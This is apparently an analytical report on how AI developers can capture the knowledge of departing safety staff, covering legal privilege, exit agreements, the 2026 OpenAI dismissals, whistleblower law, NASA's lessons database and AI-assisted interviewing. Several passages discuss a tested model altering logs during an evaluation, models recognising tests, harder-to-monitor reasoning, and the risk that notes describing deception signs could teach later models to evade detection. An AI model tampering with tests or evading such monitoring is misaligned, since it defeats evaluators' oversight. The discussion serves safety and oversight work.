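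Uber had a similar experience with a report that drew on interviews. In 2016 it was buying Otto, a self-driving truck startup co-founded by the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski. Lawyers for the two companies hired investigators to question him and others about what they had kept from their old jobs. When Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber over trade secrets, Levandowski argued that the investigators' report was privileged. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2017, and Waymo got the report.

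The notes that would help a successor most are those that many colleagues can read, and that wide access makes them the least likely to be protected by legal privilege. An AI developer should probably assume that a court may read them. Its interviewer could record what the departing evaluator observed separately from her guesses about who was to blame, and the company could then record what it did about each problem. A transcript that describes a fault in March may even help the company's defence if the fault was repaired in April. If the company did nothing for months, the transcript would seriously damage its defence, although the evaluator's testimony could be about as damaging.

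Congress partly eased this problem for hospitals in 2005 by making certain safety reports privileged if hospitals collect them for approved patient-safety organisations. AI developers have no equivalent. A similar privilege would make it safer for a company to be candid, but could make it harder for injured people to prove what the company knew.

### OpenAI's old exit agreements

A departing employee may also remember how her employer treated people who left before her. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and tied these to their shares in the company, so people who refused risked losing a great deal of money. Fingaz's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reports that the company promised to free former staff from these terms once people had objected to them. One former employee, Jacob Hilton, gave it credit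 for this but said people might still fear dismissal or a lawsuit. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said it had stopped using them.

Withdrawing those terms did not release anyone from ordinary confidentiality agreements. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that 13 current and former employees of the two companies argued in a June 2024 open letter that such agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) adds that the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. A company could reasonably reply that almost any dissatisfied employee might believe the other processes had failed.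 An internal debrief avoids that dispute because the evaluator can share confidential information with her employer without breaching her agreement.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes the company's first statement, which said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it also said that all three had broken its rules more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. In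 an internal memo, a research leader wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered in a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The three argue that he followed the rules in place at the time, when OpenAI was still writing its policies for that investigation. Balesni had been arranging commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he discussed this work with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. She says she still had access she had once needed for recruiting, and had asked the IT department to remove it. All three deny leaking information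 to the press.

Balesni said on X that he believes OpenAI dismissed the three because they put safety ahead of the company's short-term business interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a further allegation that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, which took part in METR's investigation. The three researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI to ask what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal.

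The public evidence does not settle who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with either a leak or ordinary caution, and they leave little evidence for either side. OpenAI has not published details of the violations, and the former employees naturally describe their own conduct favourably. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break an information rule while sincerely trying to do safety work.

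Current employees who cannot tell what the three did wrong may avoid anything that resembles it, including speaking frankly about an outside evaluator in a recorded debrief. Clear rules would help whichever account is correct, and the three asked OpenAI to publish some. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by supporters of AI whistleblowers, contrasts the dismissals with Sam Altman's endorsement, less than three weeks earlier, of "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. A company can offer outsiders access and punish unauthorised sharing without contradicting itself, but its staff need to know what they are allowed to share.

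The dismissals also show how quickly a company can lose the chance to debrief someone. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. According to the letter, he had been working on why it had become harder to monitor the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models. If he had unwritten hunches about the cause, his successor would have wanted to hear them. A company that suspects a leak may need to act fast and could try to arrange a debrief through lawyers later. But someone who disputes their dismissal has little reason to help, and their lawyer will probably advise them to say as little as possible.

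### Resignation statements as debriefs nobody asked for

Some people who leave explain themselves publicly in essays and posts. These overlap with a debrief because they describe what the writer learned inside the company, but they mostly give reasons and warnings, which a successor could rarely use to do the work better.

David Robinson explained his resignation from OpenAI in an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026. He wrote that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, and that this was no longer safe as its models grew more capable. Constantin reports that he thought the company was taking too little care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers. Robinson's complaint helps show how high he thought the company's safety standards were, but a successor would also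 want to know which launch had worried him most and which check his colleagues had skipped or rushed.

Jacob Coxon gave a broader warning when he left Anthropic in September, urging readers not to "underestimate the power of this technology", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he resigned two months before any of his shares would have vested, which makes it less likely that he was speaking for money but does not show that he was right. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). For a colleague making a safety decision, that admission by someone still at the company may have been more informative than Coxon's warning.

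Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, had resigned that February with a two-page, footnoted letter warning that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) calls the letter lofty. Sharma's later note, *Why I Left Anthropic*, explains that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and had not expected so many people to read it. It would be unfair to judge such a letter as a handover.

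Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same month after two years as a researcher, was more specific. She wrote in the New York Times that she had "deep reservations" about advertising in ChatGPT. According to KFGO, an American radio station, she feared that the strategy could lead to manipulation of users. She argued that people had confided in the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and that the company would have an incentive to exploit this. Someone reviewing the advertising product could test for this, for example by checking whether ads change the advice the model gives to a distressed user.

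Publicity is a poor guide to how much a statement would help a colleague. Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days and Sharma's letter had about one million in two days. Neither contained much that a successor could act on. Confidentiality agreements often cover the details a successor needs, so a careful writer leaves them out. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* similarly criticized the 2024 open letter for offering few details. These agreements don't prevent staff from sharing such details with their employer, which could have asked each of these people for specific cases before they left.

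### What whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower laws could reassure a departing employee whose debrief reveals a danger or a breach of the law, but as of late 2026 the protection they offer depends heavily on where she works and what her job is.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
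| EU whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers in the EU, including former workers and contractors | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 | Workers in Britain, including most of DeepMind's London staff | Danger to health or safety, crimes and other breaches of legal duties | The employer, certain regulators, and others under stricter conditions |
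| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress | Current and former employees and contractors | Serious dangers, breaches of federal law and security weaknesses | Federal authorities, Congress or the employer |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The evaluator probably counts as a protected employee because she assesses risk. Coxon might not have counted, because he worked on capabilities. However, California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law.

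Her false score may not meet SB 53's standard either, because a model that alters a log in a test is not close to causing a catastrophe. But SB 53 also bars developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If she reported the crashes and the company then relied on the old figure to tell the public that catastrophic risk was low, it might have broken the law, and she could have a violation to report.

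SB 53 also matters for the choice of interviewer, because it protects what a departing employee tells a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. An interviewer from another team may have no such authority. The law requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to give anyone who uses it monthly updates. An interviewer who hears about a possible danger could help the employee report it through that channel, so that she wouldn't have to rely on the interviewer's notes as proof that she reported it.

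None of these laws makes it safe for her to discuss trade secrets with anyone she chooses. A 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. But it does not cover a conversation with an outside researcher about how to design a test.

### Lessons from pilots and nuclear workers

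In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood when they could descend and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but not those of other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the collection of reports in 1976. NASA analysts remove the names from each report before adding it to a public database. The FAA can still find that pilots broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licences if they made an honest mistake, reported it within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.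 The scheme has collected about two million reports, which suggests that pilots trust it, although nobody can use voluntary reports to calculate how common a mistake is.

As in aviation, an AI developer could have staff report mistakes to someone who can't punish them. Immunity would be harder to copy because an evaluator has no government licence to lose. She mainly fears her employer, a lawsuit or a bad reference, so the employer would have to promise the immunity. Anonymity would also work less well. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but if only one person has ever run a test, anyone who reads about a fault in it will know who reported it.

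Nuclear power offers a closer parallel. Many American nuclear plants have an employee-concerns programme, which lets workers report safety problems outside their own chain of command. At some plants, the programme's staff also interview or survey departing workers. They ask whether the workers know of any unfixed safety problem and whether fear of punishment stopped anyone from raising it, then investigate the answers. The industry uses separate knowledge-loss interviews to record how to do the job. If the evaluator were asked only about unfixed problems, she would probably mention the crashes at once, but not how she reads a transcript.

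Federal law supports these programmes by barring plants from punishing workers who raise safety concerns, and workers can also go directly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Workers can still lose trust in how a plant handles their concerns. In 1996 the NRC ordered the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut to bring in an independent third party to oversee its handling of safety concerns, after finding that managers had mistreated people who raised them. An AI developer whose staff no longer trusted its own office might need similar oversight, but no American regulator has the power over AI developers that the NRC has over nuclear plants.

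### Who should hold the debrief?

The evaluator may not want to voice criticism in front of the person who best understands her work. Each possible interviewer would hear a different part of what she knows.

| Interviewer | Would they understand her? | What might keep her quiet? | Could they act on the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Usually | The manager may be part of the problem, and may write her reference | Yes, within the team |
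| A peer from another team | Usually | Fear of gossip, or the peer's lack of clearance | Only by persuading others |
| An independent internal office | Only with technical help | Doubt that the office is really independent | Yes, if it reports to the board |
| A board committee | Rarely | Formality, and fear that executives will hear of it | Yes, even against executives |
| An outside body | If it employs specialists | Her confidentiality agreement | Only if a law or contract gives it the power |

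A peer is probably the best choice for the working debrief, because he can follow the answers and has less influence over her career than her manager does. Her manager and successor can join the sessions on how to run the test, but should leave for questions such as which results the team trusted too readily.

An independent office could handle leavers' concerns in a separate conversation. Its staff need only a few questions, modelled on the nuclear ones, and a specialist they can call when an answer is technical. Half an hour with each leaver would take no more staff time than the short first conversation with a colleague, apart from any follow-up. The office should report to a board committee and tell the leaver what it found. It should also promise not to give her manager her name without her agreement, unless the law requires it, and warn her that the manager may still guess who raised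 the concern.

The board would hear too little technical detail to run every debrief, but it should be available when a complaint is about senior executives. Korbak and his colleagues addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, among others, after they were dismissed. It would have been better for the committee to hear from them in a private conversation while they still had access to their evidence.

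An outside body would depend least on the company's goodwill after the interview. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI developers alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, and interviews by outsiders could weaken that control. But an outside body would need clearance for secret projects, and a company that can end the body's contract might still influence it. It makes most sense as a second option for someone who does not trust the internal office. The company should name the body in advance and state in writing what departing staff may tell it, so nobody has to work out the rules during a dispute.

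### The danger of a single archive

The company has to store what it learns from debriefs. A collection of debriefs from safety staff would list tests that do not work, safeguards that people can get round, and secret projects that only a few colleagues know about. A rival or foreign intelligence service would find that more useful than most of the company's ordinary documents. The threat may also come from inside. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) notes that the October dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

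Suppose a developer holds 180 debriefs a year and files 15 in each of 12 team stores, and a thief has a 2 per cent chance of breaking into any one store. If the break-ins are unrelated, the chance of losing at least one store is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 per cent, but the thief would usually get only 15 debriefs. A single archive would have a 2 per cent chance of being broken into, but the thief would then get all 180. The expected loss is 3.6 debriefs either way. The single archive is still worse if a thief can combine reports, for example by matching a weak safeguard described in one with a monitoring blind spot described in another. It would also attract more determined thieves, although the company could afford to guard it better than 12 separate stores.

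The developer's own models might also read the debrief notes. If the evaluator's description of the signs of deception in a test ends up in training data, or in a folder that an AI agent can search, a later model could learn to avoid those signs. Notes on how to recognise deception should therefore stay out of both. The developer then couldn't let an ordinary AI office assistant search the whole archive, even though that would be convenient.

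A reasonable compromise is a central index that lists the topic, date and owner of each debrief, with the sensitive contents kept in separate stores that record who opens them. Even the titles in the index need careful wording, because one such as "why the log test fails" reveals a lot. Repairing faults reduces the danger more than any filing system does. Once the team has fixed the evaluator's script and rerun the test, a stolen copy of her explanation would describe a weakness that no longer exists.

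## Does anyone use what was recorded?

Staff seldom use an archive of lessons that they have to search. The best evidence comes from NASA, where auditors examined the same database twice, ten years apart. NASA set up its Lessons Learned Information System in the 1990s and told project managers to consult it before major milestones and to add their own lessons. By 2002 it held more than 900 lessons.

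For *NASA* (2002), GAO surveyed all 192 of NASA's programme and project managers, and 115 replied. Of those who replied, 27 per cent had not heard of the database before the survey, and only 23 per cent had submitted a lesson in the previous two years. Asked about NASA's systems for sharing lessons in general, 58 per cent said they could not retrieve the right lesson at the right time. Managers who did not reply may have cared even less about lessons.

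Managers complained that NASA's database covered so many topics that they had to search through irrelevant entries to find a useful one. One official said it took about two weeks to review the lessons. Others had no time to write any, or feared that admitting a mistake would damage their careers. NASA screened each lesson before adding it, but nobody checked later whether it was still true, so lessons stayed in the database indefinitely.

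NASA then improved the search function and began accepting lessons in more formats. For its *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012), the NASA Office of Inspector General questioned the managers of 28 projects launched between 2005 and 2011. Sixteen had used the database, and six of those found it useful. One manager found nothing useful there, "but we were able to say that we had checked this box". Twelve managers had contributed to the database.

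By then, NASA's rules had also become weaker. Earlier versions required managers to contribute lessons throughout a project, but from 2007 they had to do so only at the end, when the people who made the early decisions might have moved on. Centers that received more money also did not reliably contribute more lessons. Over three years, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 for this work and contributed 35 lessons, while the Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed five. Part of Glenn's money, however, paid for activities across the agency.

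The auditors doubted that the database was worth its cost, which was $782,000 in 2011. NASA's chief engineer disagreed, and he may have been right, because preventing one failure could save enough to cover many years in which the lessons went unread. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because of a mix-up between metric and English units. The spacecraft had cost $75 million to develop, enough to run the database for about 96 years at its 2011 cost. But GAO found that NASA counted visits and searches, not how often projects applied a lesson, so NASA could not tell whether the database had prevented any failures.

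### Why people ask a colleague first

NASA's managers learned from experience mostly through engineering reviews, project briefings and informal conversations. About 90 per cent said they knew the lessons of their own programme very well, and none said the same about programmes at other NASA centres. When GAO asked how to improve matters, the managers' first choice was mentoring.

Convenience explains some of this, since a colleague at the next desk is very easy to reach. In 1968 Peter Gerstberger and Thomas Allen found that research engineers chose information sources mainly for how easy they were to reach, even when other sources were technically better. Rob Cross and Lee Sproull, who interviewed managers at a consulting firm for a 2004 study, found that colleagues also gave them things a document rarely can: a better way to put the question, reassurance that a plan was sound, and the backing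 of someone others respected.

Suppose the evaluator's successor in the invented example asks a colleague whether 0.5 per cent is a low rate of tampering. The colleague might reply that she should first find out how many runs finished. If she searched for "normal tampering rate" instead, she would get an answer to her original question without learning that she needed to ask a different one first.

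Better tools may even make people consult each other more. HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026), a podcast summary, describes a field experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams. Employees given an AI system that drew on the company's own knowledge became more central in its knowledge-sharing networks, and colleagues sought out specialists more. If that result holds elsewhere, an archive could be very useful just for finding the right person to ask, provided that person still works there or is a former employee who has agreed to take calls.

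### Searching tapes by the word

Sandia's project team filmed interviews with weapons engineers and promised them that younger colleagues would be able to use the recordings from their desks. James Borders, a member of the team, built a search tool called RePAV to keep that promise. Staff transcribed each interview and linked the words to time codes in the video, so an engineer could type a keyword and go straight to the moment someone said it.

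This saves a lot of time for someone who knows what to look for. Sandia National Laboratories said that other organisations were interested in the tool, but did not report how often its own engineers searched the tapes or whether a search had changed a decision.

A keyword search also depends on the speaker and the searcher using the same word. If the evaluator said in her debrief that sessions "died", a successor who searched for "crash" would miss the passage. Language models can match passages by meaning, which largely solves that problem. But a successor who believes the score has no reason to search for either word.

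### What goes out of date

AI developers replace models so quickly that parts of a departing employee's debrief may be out of date by the time a successor reads them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a tester's description of how the first model behaved when it recognised a test might have been useful for about two months.

Other knowledge stays useful much longer. GPT-4o is an old model now, but the story of its sycophantic update could still help someone whose testers are uneasy about a new model with excellent scores. The Mars Climate Orbiter's software is also obsolete, but any two teams that exchange numbers can still confuse their units.

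One way to compare these is to give each kind of knowledge a half-life *h*, the time after which half of such items are no longer useful. The share still useful after a time *t* is then

share = 2^(−t/h)

The half-lives below are guesses, but they show how far apart the different kinds could be.

| Knowledge | What makes it out of date | Assumed half-life | Still useful after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
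| A sign that one model has recognised a test | A change in training | 3 months | 6% |
| A fault in a test | Someone repairs or retires the test | 1 year | 50% |
| Why a rule exists, or how a past decision went wrong | The danger changes or disappears | 5 years | 87% |

An out-of-date entry can do harm as well as waste time. If a new model no longer shows the cue that an earlier one gave when it recognised a test, a successor looking for that cue may wrongly conclude that the new model has not recognised the test. Each entry should therefore name the model and test it concerns, and state what would make it untrue. For a cue, "Check this again when the next model arrives" would be enough.

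Recording the reason for a rule also makes it easier to drop the rule safely. If a team knows it repeats every test three times because a server is unreliable, it can stop once it has replaced the server. Without knowing the reason, a cautious successor will keep wasting computing time, and an impatient one may drop a precaution that still matters.

### When a language model asks the questions

Language models could reduce the work of debriefing and make the records easier to reuse. A developer would give a model the departing employee's documents and recent results, and a list of what a successor needs to know. The model would ask a question, compare the answer with the list, and ask next about the most important gap. Afterwards it could transcribe the interview and label each passage by test, model and date.

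Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, tested a system of this kind. It had to work out what a company's data table meant from only the table's name and column headings. After each answer, it rewrote its description of the table, scored it out of ten and listed what was missing. If an employee mentioned someone who might know more, it questioned that person next. It recovered everything in 94.9 per cent of 864 simulations, sometimes without speaking to the only specialist.

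However, the employees were also language models, and Zuin and colleagues had given them facts that they could state when asked. The result is decent evidence that a model can piece together facts scattered across a company, but it has little bearing on whether a model can draw a hunch out of someone who is embarrassed, busy or unaware of what they know.

Evidence from real people is more limited. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) describes a model that adjusts its questions to the interviewee's expertise and checks that it isn't repeating itself. Its developers tried it in a case study of how employees use language models at work, and asked participants to rate the interview. People can rate an interview highly even if it leaves out what their successor needs, so an AI developer would also want to know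 whether the interview helped the successor do the job better.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, did measure how well newcomers performed. They gave GPT-4o records of 320 mathematics mistakes by children, each with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert, and asked it to work out the steps the experts followed. Then 456 people who had never tutored mathematics wrote replies to new mistakes, with either the model's steps, a three-step method that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with four expert tutors, or no guidance.

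On a ten-point scale, people without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts. Those with the interview-based method scored 0.43 below, and those with the steps from the tutoring records scored about the same as the experts. When GPT-4o wrote the steps without seeing the records, they helped no more than the interview-based method.

The study's title overstates this result a little. The advantage over the interview-based method came mainly from replies that sounded more caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. A language model did the scoring, although experienced tutors rated a sample of replies as a check. Still, the comparison suggests a low-effort addition to a debrief. The evaluator and a less experienced colleague could each mark the same 100 transcripts, and a model could look for how their verdicts differ. Her colleagues would then have to test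 the model's explanation on new transcripts, since it might be as wrong as the evaluator's own.

### Bringing up the right passage

A system that shows people a relevant debrief passage when they have a decision to make would help most with the problem NASA had. In 2002 a NASA team drafted a plan to deliver key information to people as they made critical decisions, but the agency never finalised it. Such a system is fairly easy to build with a language model. When someone opened a release review that cited the evaluator's test, the system would search the debriefs for passages about that test and display the most relevant one, with its date and a link to the recording.

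Several recent designs include parts of this. *Expert Mind* (2026) proposes a searchable store of knowledge for the energy industry, built from interviews and from sessions in which experts think aloud as they solve problems. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) proposes leaving the knowledge with each employee's AI assistant, which stores the decisions and reasons that come up while they work together. With the employee's permission, a colleague's assistant can search that memory. When the employee leaves, the memory becomes a read-only "ghost archive" for a set period.

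*Hivemind* exists only as a prototype. It passed nine functional checks using three invented users, Alice, Bob and Carol. In one, Alice's assistant sent a query about a pharmaceutical compound registry and found the answer in Bob's notes, which he had filed under "drug-discovery". Sundaresan states that these checks don't show whether the system is useful at work, and that it cannot find anything an employee never mentioned to an assistant. The evaluator's knowledge of the crashes would be in her ghost archive only if she had discussed them with her assistant.

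Too many alerts would cause the same problem NASA's managers had with irrelevant lessons. If every release review began with 30 passages from former employees, people would soon stop reading them. A developer could start by showing one or two and ask reviewers to mark whether each had affected the decision. It would then know how often the passages affected decisions, a figure NASA lacked.

### What can go wrong

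A language model summarising a debrief may add a plausible detail that nobody said, or make a figure look more exact than it is. For example, the evaluator might explain that the tested model altered the log in 2 of the 60 runs that reached it, and the summary might give "a true tampering rate of 3.3 per cent". With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 12 per cent. Her successor may not notice the mistake, so the evaluator needs to check the summary as she would any other write-up.

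An AI interviewer could also leak what it is told. A developer should not use its newest model to interview the evaluator about how she recognises that model's deception. An older model running on isolated computers would be safer.

People may also hold back when they expect an AI system to use what they say. Song, Zhu and colleagues (*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, 2026) had 61 professionals complete a simulated task in their own field, such as handling a private complaint about a manager. They then asked whether the company could reuse the work and the knowledge in it. 30 of 31 people agreed when other professionals would be the users, compared with 23 of 30 when AI systems would be. Five people in the AI group worried about being replaced, but only one in the other group did. In both groups, the most common worry was that someone would apply their knowledge without its context.

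A large online experiment in *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) also found that American workers withheld expertise once they knew it could train AI to replicate them. A departing evaluator has less reason to fear that her old employer will replace her, but she may not want to make her former colleagues replaceable or share the expertise her new employer hired her for.

Giving people credit might help. *Creating AI Coworkers*, a registered trial with real employees, offers half of them recognition, career advancement and intellectual property they can take with them if they build AI systems from what they know. It has not yet reported results. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) recommends recording who contributed what as they contribute it, and agreeing in advance what happens to those contributions when someone leaves. Such a record would also help a successor by showing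 whose opinion she was reading and how old it was.

### When AI agents do the work

AI agents now write much of AI developers' code and do a growing share of their research, and software can log every command they run. If an agent had run the evaluator's test, its log would list all 340 crashes, and another model could check it for faults. In *TasteVal*, for example, a model read the transcripts and logs after each run for signs that a submission had earned its score by breaking the rules, and a person confirmed every case it flagged.

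A debrief would then matter less for ordinary faults and more for judgement about which tests to run and which results to believe. Models are catching up in that judgement too, though unevenly. In *TasteVal*, a model or a human expert proposed experiments and the same coding agent ran them, with 40 hours on a single chip for each attempt. The main measure, efficiency, compares the computing time each needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, though this estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Since December 2025 the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months.

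The models were still worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. An evaluator who doubts a score of 0.5 per cent is making a similar judgement to those experts.

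*TasteVal* also gave models a quick and reliable score for each attempt, which safety researchers seldom have. When its developers hid the scoring method on four of the eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. *TasteVal* does not measure how well models choose problems to work on. In Anthropic's *TASTE* study, where nobody could run an experiment to settle the answer, most models did little better than chance.

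For now, an interviewer could use the logs to learn most of what the evaluator ran, and ask her why she chose that test, what she decided not to test, and when she last disbelieved a good result. This advice may need revising within a year if models keep improving at the recent rate.

### A chain of four chances

A debrief helps a later decision only if the departing employee mentions what she knows, it is still true when the decision comes, someone finds it in time, and the people deciding believe it. The chance that all four happen is

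P = e × v × f × b

where e, v, f and b are the chances that the knowledge is elicited, still valid, found and believed, each assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded.

Suppose the decision comes four months after the evaluator leaves. The half-lives above then give the chance that each item is still valid. The table uses 20 per cent for the chance that someone finds it, which is close to the share of NASA managers (6 in 28) who found their database useful. The other numbers are guesses.

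| What the evaluator knows | Elicited | Still valid | Found in time | Believed | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The script counts crashes as honest behaviour | 90% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 12% |
| Why her team abandoned an earlier test | 70% | 95% | 20% | 60% | 8% |
| Signs that a model has recognised a test | 50% | 40% | 20% | 50% | 2% |

On these numbers, better interviewing would not help much with the crashes. Even if she were certain to mention them, the total would rise only from 12 to 13 per cent. A system that brought up the right passage 80 per cent of the time would increase the total to 46 per cent for the crashes and 32 per cent for the abandoned test.

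If her colleagues repaired the script before she left, only two of the four chances would matter: that she mentions the crashes and that they believe her. They would then fix the fault 72 per cent of the time.

The signs she reads in transcripts are harder to save. Even if someone always found the right passage, the total would reach only 10 per cent, because the signs go out of date quickly and an executive has little reason to trust a description of them.
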